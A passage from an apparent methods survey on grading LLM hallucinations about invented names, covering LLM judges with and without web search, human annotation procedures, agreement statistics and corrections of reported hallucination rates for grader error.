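| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | About 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | About 7 |

GPT-5.4 does best on both measures, but the ranking of the other two depends on which one is used. Llama 4 Scout accepts more than twice as many invented names as DeepSeek V3.2, while DeepSeek V3.2 makes more than three times as many statements. The number of accepted names matters more to a user who only wants to know whether the Valdora Strait exists, while someone building a database from the models' output would care more about the number of false statements.

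The number of statements also depends on the prompt, which told the models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and obscure ones only 5 or 10. A model that takes an invented name for something famous may therefore write a longer list. If a model stated that the National Archive of Future Events is fictional, the program would count that correct statement as a hallucination. Because the format doesn't let models express doubt, the test can't show how a model would have hedged in ordinary prose.

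### Judging with and without web search

A language model grading answers about invented names usually doesn't need to search the web, because the tester has already checked that the named things don't exist. Searching again for every answer would cost more and could produce different results from one week to the next.

Search becomes useful when an answer mentions something real. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event by that name, but then said that a Delta plane was briefly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen marked that claim as hallucinated. They found such errors by checking answers by hand, and a judge with a search tool could check many more.

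Obeso and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They used a language model with web search to mark which names, dates and citations in long answers had no support. They then trained small classifiers to predict those marks from the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. These classifiers can flag a suspicious name while the model is still writing, without a web search. But they are trained on the search-equipped model's labels, so they may also learn its mistakes.

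Lu and colleagues used a search-backed judge for the narrower purpose of checking whether wrong answers about real people and things were at least of the right kind. They instructed the judge not to count nonexistent people as plausible answers, and it called 11,298 of the 13,960 wrong answers (80.9%) plausible. One model had named "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, but the researchers say that no publicly known person has that name. The invented name was in the model's answer and not in the question, so nobody could have checked it in advance.

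A failed search doesn't prove that a claim is false. To check statements about real subjects, Giordano and Razniewski collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages per subject. On a sample of 100 subjects, they estimated that 20 pages contained 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of that in 200. A judge given only the smaller collection will find no support for some true statements. This is another reason to separate "unsupported" from "false", as their judge does.

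Search can also lead a judge to treat a nonexistent thing as real. Giordano and Razniewski's list of nonexistent things includes the iPhone 19 Pro, and a web search for a future iPhone can easily turn up rumors about its features. Planted pages like those about bixonimania pose a similar risk. Giordano and Razniewski sensibly tell their judge to answer "neutral" if the passages contradict each other, but this only helps if the search finds a page that exposes the hoax as well as one that repeats it.

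Bang and colleagues avoid web search for their long answers because today's web contains things the model never saw in training. They use Wikipedia as a rough substitute for the training data, though 5% of the claims that people checked couldn't be verified there.

### When the judge doesn't know the name is invented

An LLM judge can itself hallucinate about invented names. *HalluLens* used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both a tested model and the judge. When tested, it accepted 40.73% of the invented species and medicines as real, and 57.67% of the invented bacteria. The printed instructions for the judge left out that the names were made up. One labeled example for medicines is about Acivir Cream, a real brand of antiviral cream, so the judge might infer that some of the names are real.

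Gemini 2.5 Flash may have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues had it rate, without web search, how much their 3,000 made-up subjects resembled real things on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the 15 types of question in their test ranged from 3.30 to 4.99. Gemini was rating how the names looked, not whether the things existed, but it clearly would not reject these names on sight.

A judge that is wrong about whether a subject exists can still give the right label. If an answer says "I couldn't find any information on this species", it shows no belief in the species, even if the judge treats the species as real. The rule based on specific values doesn't depend on whether the subject exists. The risk of a wrong label is greatest when the belief rule is applied to ambiguous answers. Suppose a model writes that a medicine "isn't widely recognized". A judge that identifies the medicine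 as invented will probably read this as doubt about whether it exists, but one that mistakes it for a real medicine may read it as a comment on an obscure brand.

Grading the same answers with and without a statement that the name is invented would be an easy way to measure this effect. None of the three studies reports doing so.

Telling the judge that an entity doesn't exist also has a disadvantage, because the judge can't correct the tester's mistakes. For example, if the tester lists "Ava Tropical depression" as nonexistent, the judge will probably fail a model that takes it for the real Cyclone Ava and gives the correct date. Telling the judge still seems better, as long as the tester has checked the names carefully. The judge could also have a separate label for answers that identify something real with a similar name.

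### Hedges and cautious openings

A judge might pass a fabrication because it sounds modest, and the examples that Bang and colleagues print for species could encourage this. Both answers labeled "doesn't believe" begin by saying that the model couldn't find any information, while neither answer labeled "believes" begins that way. A judge could learn from this to look at an answer's opening, and F has the kind of opening that would mislead it. An extra example that begins with a disclaimer and then invents a detail would make the rule clearer.

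No one has directly measured how often this happens with invented names. A tester could take confident fabrications such as "It was founded in 1998", add hedges of different strengths and see when the judge's label changes. The label should never change under the rule from Lu and colleagues, but it should change at some point under the two-label rule from Jung and Gonen, and the experiment would show what the judge counts as "sufficient".

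Blanket refusals are a known difficulty. Bang and colleagues gave the two Gemma 2 models rates of zero on invented medicines, but those rates didn't come from the judge, so a reader can't tell what rates the judge would have produced. They also suggest that anyone testing other models check how those models word their refusals, which is good advice but means the method isn't fully automatic.

### Judges that grade their own relatives

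A common worry about LLM judges is that they favor answers from their own model or from others by the same developer. With invented names, a judge might do this because it more easily recognizes abstentions written in its own style, or because it shares a false belief with a closely related model and so misses the error in that model's answer.

Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade its own answers and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It labeled between 17.74% and 40.34% of its own answers as hallucinations, depending on the type of question and whether the names were terms or entities. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, the range was 4.08% to 12.25%. Gemma 3 12B, another Google model, also received very high hallucination rates. The judge therefore didn't automatically favor its own answers, but their true hallucination rate could still be higher than the measured rate, and the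 paper has no second judge for comparison.

*HalluLens* gives more reason to suspect favoritism, because its judge was a Llama 3.1 model and the three lowest false acceptance rates out of 13 all went to Llama 3.1 models, including the judge itself. But Llama-3.3-70B, a newer relative, came out in the middle of the table at 40.82%, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the family. Jung and Gonen used a judge from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six main models they tested, so at least that model's good score in *HalluLens* probably isn't due to favoritism.

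Neither study can rule out a bias of a few percentage points. Checking for one requires judges from at least two developers to label the same answers, ideally with separate human labels for each tested model. If each judge labels fewer answers as hallucinations than the human annotators do for its own family of models, but not for the other family, favoritism is the likely explanation.

### Changes in wording and version

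The best evidence that the wording of a grading instruction matters comes from ordinary factual questions. When Valjakka and colleagues rewrote the instruction for GPT-5.4, the model wrongly flagged far fewer correct answers but missed some hallucinations. The three studies of invented names described here used different rules on different answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The "sufficient uncertainty" rule seems the most sensitive to wording, since replacing "sufficient" with "some" or "clear" could change the labels of many hedged answers.

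The judge can also change or disappear. Bang and colleagues note that the original judge for TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, was a specially trained version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. For their own test, they chose an open-weight judge, which anyone with enough computing power can keep running.

Even a deliberate upgrade of the judge makes old and new results hard to compare. Giordano and Razniewski used Llama 4 Scout as the judge in an early experiment and later switched to Gemma 4 26B. They warn readers not to compare scores from the two setups, which also differed in sample size. Keeping the old judge isn't a good solution, because a newer one will often read answers better. If testers save the original answers, they can grade all of them again with the new judge and report both sets of labels to show how much of a model's apparent improvement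 comes from the judge.

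## Human annotation and agreement with automatic graders

When two automatic graders label an answer differently, a third can't show which of them is right. Testers have people label a sample of the answers, treat those labels as correct and count how often the automatic grader disagrees with them. The result depends on who the people were, what they knew and how they worked, which published studies often describe only briefly.

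People grade only a sample of the answers because labeling all of them would take too long. Jung and Gonen's main experiment involved about 1.5 million answers. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 12,500 hours to label them, or roughly six years of full-time work.

### The annotation procedure

A careful procedure has five steps:

1. The tester writes a rubric that defines each label and gives examples.
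2. Annotators practise on answers that the tester has already labelled, and discuss the ones they got wrong.
3. The tester hides anything that could sway them, such as the name of the model and the judge's label.
4. At least two people label each answer without consulting each other.
5. Someone settles the disagreements, by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a further annotator. This step is called adjudication.

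The practice set for the Melbourne Screams questions should include answers that are hard to grade, such as "I'm not certain, but it was founded in 1998" (answer C). An annotator who has seen only "I have no record of a festival by that name" and "It was founded in 1998 by two film students" hasn't learned how to grade C. If the annotators keep disagreeing about C, the rubric probably needs another sentence, and they should then label those answers again.

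The tester should calculate agreement from the labels people gave before adjudication. Afterwards the annotators agree on everything by construction.

Hiding the judge's label matters because a person who sees "refusal" next to an ambiguous answer may just accept it. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the people who checked 200 of their judge's labels could see those labels first. Seeing the labels would probably have made little difference for answers as short as theirs, but it could make a large difference for long, hedged ones.

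A rubric also needs a label for cases the annotator can't decide, so that they don't have to guess. When Bang and colleagues had people check 250 automatically written answer keys, the annotators could mark a key as impossible to verify. They found 243 correct and two partly correct, which leaves about five they couldn't verify.

The same group had annotators check claims from long answers about real subjects in two stages. Annotators first read each claim with the five Wikipedia passages that the judge had received, and decided whether the passages supported it, refuted it or did neither. If neither, they searched Wikipedia themselves. The automatic verdicts matched the human ones on only 76.8% of 500 claims.

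The two stages help explain those disagreements. The search failed on 15.4% of the claims, but the judge still reached the right verdict on 6.8%. If both percentages refer to all 500 claims, a failed search can account for about 43 of the wrong verdicts. The other 73 or so must have another cause, such as the judge misreading a passage. A single human label per claim couldn't have separated the errors that followed a failed search from the rest.

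### What people notice

People are used to working out what a speaker takes for granted. A reader of "No founding date is recorded for this festival" (answer E) will assume that the festival exists. A reader who finishes "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event" (answer F) will also notice that the second sentence contradicts the first.

Current judges may be just as good at this. Studies that treat the human label as correct can't show a judge doing better than people, since they count every disagreement as the judge's mistake. If a judge correctly fails F and a tired annotator passes it, the judge's measured accuracy goes down.

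People can also report problems that nobody asked them to look for. Jung and Gonen found hallucinated claims in some abstentions by reading the answers themselves. Their judge could have followed its instruction perfectly without reporting these claims.

Some annotators know things that no search would turn up. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked models for a biography of himself and marked the errors. He is a software researcher and not widely known, so a model might well have little information about him. One model falsely claimed that he was interested in photography, and an outside annotator would have had no way to detect the error.

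Monperrus then tested five judges. Each received a biography and a list of the false claims he had found across all the biographies, and had to identify which ones appeared in that biography. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. GPT-4o-mini, the lowest scorer, had made no errors in its own biography of him, while Gemini 3 Pro, the highest, had made four. One subject and five judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a model can make few factual errors in its own writing and still be a poor judge.

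These judges could only find errors that were already on the list. Grading answers about an invented festival requires knowing only that the festival is made up.

### How people go wrong

That advantage disappears if annotators aren't told that the name is invented. The description of "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico looks reasonable to anyone who isn't a botanist. An annotator who looks the plant up and finds nothing may conclude that it is just obscure. The rubric should therefore state that the plant doesn't exist, and annotators should have a way to flag a name they think is real.

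Long answers tire annotators, who are more likely to miss a fabricated detail in the fifth paragraph than in the first, especially if the answer opens with a disclaimer. Counting errors is even harder than noticing them. In Monperrus's study, the longest biography was eight times the length of the shortest, and he recorded only that it contained at least ten errors. He also reported eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the table. He knew the subject as well as anyone could, but he was the only annotator, so there was no second count to compare with his.

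Annotators also differ in how much hedging they require. One may think "I'm not certain" is enough of a warning in answer C, while another may think the date cancels it. Both could be following the instruction to look for "sufficient" uncertainty. Training can bring their judgments closer together, but only if the rubric defines "sufficient."

Jung and Gonen published the kappas between the two people who rated the names in their study from 1 to 5. These kappas show how much people can disagree when a scale is loosely defined.

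| Names | Question | Kappa between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | How plausible is the name? | 0.056 |
| Terms | How specific is it? | 0.397 |
| Entities | How plausible is the name? | 0.319 |
| Entities | How specific is it? | 0.552 |

The raters agreed on the plausibility of terms barely more often than chance would predict. Exact agreement is difficult on a five-point scale, and ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so the figures may understate how close the raters were. They were also judging the names, not a model's answers. Still, the low agreement in the table is a reason to define each point on a scale before using it to grade how uncertain an answer sounds.

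Researchers often label their own data. They know the rubric best and will make fewer careless mistakes. But an author who also wrote the judge's instruction will tend to read an unclear phrase in it the way it was meant. A newcomer might read it differently, which would reveal that the phrase is unclear. Authors also usually hope that the judge is accurate, which is a good reason to hide the judge's labels from authors while they annotate.

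### Hypothetical terms and clinical details

*HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Temizel, 2024) was an early attempt to automate this kind of grading. It used language models both to write questions about hypothetical terms and to detect hallucinations in the answers, and it reported that the detectors were wrong 6% of the time. The models are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, although later studies report similar error rates.

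In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues planted one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition in each of 300 patient descriptions, which physicians validated. Six models produced 5,400 responses, and the researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail. On average, 66% of responses did so under default settings, and 44% did when the prompt was designed to discourage it.

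In a test like *HalluLens*, the whole question is about the invented entity. Here the entity is one detail among many real ones, so the grader has to find the sentences about it. Suppose a case description mentions a raised level of an invented blood protein. A model has clearly elaborated on the protein if it says the raised level points to kidney damage. If it only repeats the level in its summary of the case, it may not have elaborated, but a doctor who reads the summary could still think the protein is real.

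The example also shows why expertise isn't enough. Medicine has thousands of tests, and a physician who hasn't heard of one may assume it belongs to another specialty. All annotators, including experts, therefore need to know which detail is invented.

### How often judges agree with people

The table lists the raw agreement figures from two of the studies. In every row except the first and third, the judge graded answers about real entities.

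| Study | What the judge decided | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Does the answer treat an invented thing as real? | 440 answers | 94.77% | Not given |
| Bang and colleagues | Does Wikipedia support this claim? | 500 claims | 76.8% | Not given |
| Lu and colleagues | Refusal or hallucination, for made-up subjects | 200 answers | 100% | Not given |
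| Lu and colleagues | Correct, refusal or hallucination, for real subjects | 120 answers | 83.3% | 0.750 |
| Lu and colleagues | Is a wrong answer at least plausible? (three labels) | 120 answers | 85.8% | 0.742 |
| Lu and colleagues | The same, merged into two labels | 120 answers | 86.7% | 0.734 |

The judge's grades matched the human assessments on 417 of 440 answers, or 94.77%. Given sampling error, the true rate is probably between 92% and 97%. The sample covered 11 of the 13 models tested, with about 40 answers per model if evenly divided. That is too few to tell whether the judge was less accurate on some models than on others.

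In describing this check, Bang and colleagues don't say how many people labelled each answer or how many of the 23 disagreements were false alarms rather than misses. The published false acceptance rates are slightly too high if most were false alarms, and too low if most were misses.

The score for made-up subjects in the study by Lu and colleagues was perfect because the answers were short and the rule was strict, which left little to interpret. The 200 answers were also spread across 15 types of question and four models, or about three answers per combination, so the check could easily have missed a problem confined to, for example, one model's answers about superheroes.

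The paper gives no kappa for this sample, but perfect agreement means a kappa of 1 if both labels appeared in it. Both almost certainly did, because on average Mistral 7B hallucinated on about half of these questions and refused the rest.

The last two rows show that raw agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. Merging two of the three labels removed one disagreement, so raw agreement rose slightly. But kappa fell, because having fewer labels raised the agreement expected by chance from about 45% to 50%.

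Comparing a judge with a human annotator requires knowing how often people agree with each other, which none of these figures measure. A judge that matches two annotators on 94.77% of the answers is about as good as another annotator if the two would agree with each other on 95%, but noticeably worse if they would agree on 99%. On ordinary factual questions, the two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues had a kappa of 0.808, so some disagreement between people is normal even with an answer key.

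### The alternative annotator test

Jung and Gonen compared their judge directly with people. Four graduate students decided whether each of 120 answers, drawn from different datasets and types of question, was an abstention. One was an author, and the other three were lab volunteers with experience in language research. Jung and Gonen needed their own check because they had changed the wording of the judge's instruction, which they adapted from AbstentionBench, and because a judge that accurately classifies answers to many kinds of unanswerable question won't necessarily do so for questions about invented names.

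They used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror introduced in 2025. The test asks whether a judge could take the place of one of the annotators without making the labels worse. It works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the person left out, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
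3. Give a point to whichever share is higher. If they are equal, give a point to both.
4. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge scored a point, and the share on which the person did.
5. Test statistically whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the judge beats that annotator.
6. Repeat for every annotator.

In symbols, let ρⱼ(judge) and ρⱼ(person) be the two shares from step 4 when annotator j is left out. The judge beats annotator j if the data show that

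ρⱼ(judge) > ρⱼ(person) − ε

The winning rate is the proportion of annotators that the judge beats, and a judge passes if it beats at least half of them. The advantage probability is the average of ρⱼ(judge) over all annotators.

The margin lets a tester accept a judge that is slightly worse than a person, because the judge is much cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin when human labels are expensive, as expert labels are.

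Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal label answer C a fabrication, while Dee and the judge label it an abstention.

| Left out | Others who agree with that person | Others who agree with the judge | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Ann |
| Ben | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Ben |
| Cal | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Cal |
| Dee | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Both |

The judge scores in only one of the four comparisons. If all four annotators had labelled C a fabrication, the judge would have scored in none. If they had split two against two, it would have scored in all four whichever label it chose, so an answer that divides the annotators evenly can't count against the judge.

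### What the result means

Jung and Gonen set the margin at 0.15 and got a winning rate of 1.00 and an advantage probability of 0.98. The winning rate means that the judge counted as beating all four annotators, but with this margin it shows only that the judge wasn't worse than any of them by 0.15 or more at agreeing with the other annotators. Jung and Gonen make the stronger claim that the judge agreed with the other annotators at least as often as any single person did.

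The advantage probability is more informative. It means that in 98% of the comparisons, the judge matched the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out did, not that the judge was right about 98% of the answers. Many of those comparisons must have been ties on easy answers.

If every annotator labelled every answer, there were 4 × 120 = 480 comparisons, and the judge's label differed from the annotator's in 8 to 12 of them. Each answer on which the judge contradicted a majority of the annotators accounts for three or four of these differences, so there were only about two to four such answers among the 120.

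That is a good result. It implies that the judge agreed with the majority on at least 96% of the answers, excluding any on which the annotators split evenly. The sample is small, though, so the true rate at which the judge contradicts a majority could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 7%. The published result also doesn't show whether the judge's errors were false alarms or misses.

The test compares the judge only with these four annotators. If all four had labelled the answers at random, the judge would still have beaten most of them most of the time, with an advantage probability of about 0.75, because nobody can predict random labels well. The 0.98 therefore shows that the annotators weren't labelling at random. It doesn't measure how often they agreed with each other, which Jung and Gonen don't report.

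The four annotators were also all graduate students who could be expected to know what researchers mean by abstention. They may have shared a reading of "sufficient uncertainty" that a patient or a lawyer wouldn't. Repeating the test with annotators from outside the field would show whether that matters. Rerunning it without the author's labels would be even simpler, since three annotators are enough.

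### When one label dominates

A grader can have high agreement and still be useless if nearly all the answers deserve the same label. By the judge's count, Llama-3.1-405B accepted only 2.28% of the names that Bang and colleagues had language models brainstorm. A program that labelled every answer an abstention, without reading any, would agree with the judge almost 98% of the time but miss every fabrication.

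The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Suppose 114 of 120 answers are clear abstentions, six are clear fabrications, and the four annotators agree on all of them. A program that labels every answer an abstention is wrong only on the six fabrications, so its advantage probability is 0.95. Each annotator scores 1.00, but the difference of 0.05 is well within a margin of 0.15, so the program beats all four and gets a winning rate of 1.00.

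This probably isn't what happened in the study by Jung and Gonen. The hallucination rate in their full results averages about 25% across the six main models and four question types. If the sample of 120 was similar, it contained about 30 fabrications, and a program that always answered "abstention" would have had an advantage probability of about 0.75 and failed the test. Reporting the number of each label in the sample would have settled this.

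The meaning of the 94.77% agreement in the study by Bang and colleagues also depends on the mix of labels. The average false acceptance rate over their 13 models is about 41%. If the judge and the annotators each marked that share of the sampled answers as treating the invented thing as real, kappa would be about 0.89, which is very good. If each marked only 5%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45, and they would have agreed on only about half of the fabrications. The sample was probably closer to the first case, since it drew on so many models.

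Other performance measures have a similar problem when hallucinations are the most common label. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained programs to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The area under the precision-recall curve was high largely because most of the answers were hallucinations. A detector that ranks answers at random scores roughly the share of hallucinations on this measure, so it would score about 0.8 if 80% of the answers were hallucinated. The researchers relied mainly on AUROC, on which random ranking scores 0.5 regardless of that share.

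If a model like Llama-3.1-405B is asked about invented names, a random sample of 200 answers might contain only a handful of fabrications, too few to show how often the judge misses them. The simplest remedy is to choose the sample by the judge's label. A tester could have people read 100 answers the judge called fabrications and 100 it called abstentions, and report the agreement for each group separately.

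### Agreement on a mistaken rule

Even perfect agreement shows only that the judge and the annotators apply the rubric in the same way. Answer E, "No founding date is recorded for this festival", is a refusal under Lu and colleagues' rule and a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' rule. Both studies could report 100% agreement on E while giving it opposite labels.

The same applies to errors that a rubric leaves out. People and judges who follow the instruction from Jung and Gonen may well agree that an answer is an abstention even if it makes a false claim about something else. Adding more annotators won't change that label, because they will all answer the same question.

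To test the rubric itself, a researcher would need people who haven't read it. They could read an answer as ordinary users would, then say whether they think the festival exists and whether they learned anything about it. If most of them believe the festival exists after reading E, a rule that passes E isn't measuring whether answers mislead people. The researcher could also test how strong a warning C needs before these readers stop believing the date, and define "sufficient uncertainty" by that effect.

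## How grading errors change reported hallucination rates

A reported hallucination rate is the share of answers that a grader labels as fabrications. Missed fabrications lower this rate, and false alarms raise it. A tester who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can calculate the true rate from the reported one. The true rate here is the one careful people would find by applying the same grading rule to every answer, so the calculation doesn't correct for a bad rule.

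### The observed rate

Let θ be the true rate, s the share of fabrications that the grader catches (one minus the miss rate) and f the false alarm rate. A share θ of the answers are fabrications, and the grader flags s of those. The other 1 − θ are abstentions, and it flags f of those. So:

observed rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Suppose a model fabricates 10% of the time and abstains otherwise, and the grader flags 95% of fabrications but also 5% of abstentions. The reported hallucination rate is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%. Nearly a third of the flagged answers are abstentions, even though the grader is right 95% of the time.

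Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the direction of the error for any judge that gives two labels. In the notation used here, misses and false alarms cancel when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − s), which is 50% in this example. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. For a model that rarely fabricates, false alarms usually distort the observed rate more than misses do, because there are many abstentions to mislabel and few fabrications to miss. Even a model that never fabricates has an observed rate of f.

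A very low observed rate therefore limits the number of false alarms. On date questions about invented festivals, Jung and Gonen's judge flagged about two of Llama 3.1 8B's 920 answers, so at most about two were false alarms, but the judge could still have missed any number of fabrications.

### When the better model looks worse

Suppose model A fabricates 10% of the time and model B 30%, and a tester grades 1,000 answers from each with a phrase list. The list lacks the wording A usually uses to decline, so it wrongly flags 30% of A's abstentions as fabrications, but only 2% of B's. It catches 98% of A's fabrications and 90% of B's.

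| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 100 | 300 |
| Fabrications that the list flags | 98 | 270 |
| Abstentions | 900 | 700 |
| Abstentions that the list flags | 270 | 14 |
| All flagged answers | 368 | 284 |
| Observed rate | 36.8% | 28.4% |

B fabricates three times as often as A, but grading with the list gives A the higher hallucination rate. The list labels 72.8% of A's answers correctly and 95.6% of B's. A tester who checked a sample of answers from both models would find about 84% agreement with human labels and might not notice that most of the errors count against A.

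If the grader flags fabrications at the same rate s for both models, and abstentions at the same rate f, the difference between their observed hallucination rates is (s − f) times the true difference. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as s is greater than f.

Small grading errors can reverse the ranking of two models with similar hallucination rates. Suppose two models' true hallucination rates are 7% and 9%, and a judge catches 95% of both models' fabrications. If the judge also mislabels 5% of the first model's abstentions and 1% of the second's as fabrications, the observed rates are 11.3% and 9.5%.

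The two lowest average hallucination rates among the six main models in *PHANTOMBENCH* are 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Grading errors could account for this 1.8-point gap, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Gemma 3 12B has a rate of 73.3%. If its true rate were no higher than Qwen's, the judge's error rates on the two models would have to add up to at least 64 percentage points, which is implausible given how well the judge agreed with human annotators.

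### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for θ gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For model A it gives (0.368 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.10, and for model B (0.284 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.30, which puts the two models back in the correct order.

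The denominator, s − f, measures the grader's quality and is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags abstentions as often as fabrications. The correction divides by J, so any error in the numerator has a larger effect on the corrected rate as J falls.

A tester has to estimate s and f by having people label some of the answers. The result is then uncertain because both the graded answers and the human labels are limited in number. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and labels 30% of all answers as correct. About 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, are then enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

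They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models. But the confidence intervals were about 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 labelled as similar or not. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and randomly varied error rates to estimate the result's uncertainty. They state their main assumption, that GPT-5.4's error rates are the same throughout the data. With a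 false alarm rate of 3/94, or 3.2%, any observed rate below 3.2% would produce a negative corrected rate.

### When the correction is unsafe

The correction is unreliable when there are few human labels. Suppose people label only 10 of model A's abstentions and find that the phrase list wrongly flagged three. The tester estimates f at 30% and gets the correct hallucination rate, 10%. If the sample had contained four false alarms, the corrected rate would be −6%, and with two it would be 22%.

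This has happened with real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend are in a given catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, the human-labelled items included only three that weren't in the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A tester can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but an estimate of 22% looks reasonable even if it is wrong too.

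Correcting different models with the same grading error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the tester pools equal numbers of each kind of answer from models A and B and estimates that the phrase list catches 94% of fabrications and flags 16% of abstentions. The corrected rates are then 26.7% for A and 15.9% for B. The models are still ranked in the wrong order, and the gap between them has grown from 8.4 points to 10.8.

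Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure of this kind on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge performed poorly on both models, especially Gemma, where its J was 0.094, compared with 0.382 for Qwen.

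Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. Even a small difference in J doesn't guarantee that the comparison is right. On mathematics questions, the difference could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

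Judges seem to grade answers about invented names far more accurately than this, so dividing by J should magnify errors only slightly. But their error rates may differ by model, and none of the main studies of invented names reports them for each model.

There are alternatives that avoid dividing by J. One of them, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

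The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Fiedler, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method is more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction when there are two labels. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

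Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because PPI++ and similar methods can give wrong estimates if fabrications are more common in the labelled sample than in the test. That is a good reason not to reuse old labels, but a tester can avoid the problem by labelling a new random sample of each model's answers.

A tester can also sample flagged and unflagged answers separately and weight the results:

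true rate = observed rate × share of flagged answers that are fabrications + (1 − observed rate) × share of unflagged answers that are fabrications

If people read 100 of model A's flagged answers and 100 of the others, they should find about 27 fabrications in the first group and probably none in the second. The estimated hallucination rate is then 0.368 × 0.27, or about 10%, with a margin of a few points. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with f estimated from 100 labelled abstentions, has a margin of about 12 points either way. Like PPI++, sampling from both groups requires labels for each model.

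Sometimes it is better to have people label a random sample than to use the grader. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when this is so, assuming that the grader can grade an unlimited number of answers. If it correctly grades 95% of hallucinated answers and 95% of the others, its corrected rate is more precise than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels only when the true hallucination rate is between about 6% and 94%. Several of the better models in tests of invented names may well have rates below 6%.

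### A rate lower than the judge's disagreement with people

The lowest false acceptance rate in *HalluLens* on names that language models brainstormed is 2.28%, from Llama-3.1-405B. In the check by Bang and colleagues, the judge disagreed with people on 5.23% of answers. That disagreement rate doesn't establish that the 2.28% is just noise, or that the true rate is between zero and 7.5%.

The 5.23% error rate comes from a sample of answers by 11 models, and it counts misses and false alarms together. If there were equal numbers of each, they would cancel out and the average hallucination rate would be right. In the study of recommendations, the judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the reported rate was off by only 4 points. Those figures imply about 200 labelled items, so the judge was wrong about 12% of them.

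The judge flagged 2.28% of Llama-3.1-405B's answers as hallucinations. If it had been wrong about exactly 5.23% of the answers, false alarms could account for at most 2.28% of all answers, so misses would account for at least 2.95%. The true hallucination rate would then be between 2.95% and 7.51%, higher than the reported 2.28%.

The judge probably did better than that on Llama-3.1-405B, because a model that nearly always declines produces few answers that are hard to grade. If the judge misgraded only 1% of all the model's answers, the true rate is between 1.28% and 3.28%. But nobody has published the judge's error rate for this model alone, so the second decimal place in 2.28% means very little.

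Grading errors matter more when comparing models with similar rates. Llama-3.1-8B, in second place on these names with a rate of 6.58%, is close enough to first place for grading errors to affect the comparison. Mistral-7B's rate is 77.98%, and no plausible number of errors would bring it near the top.

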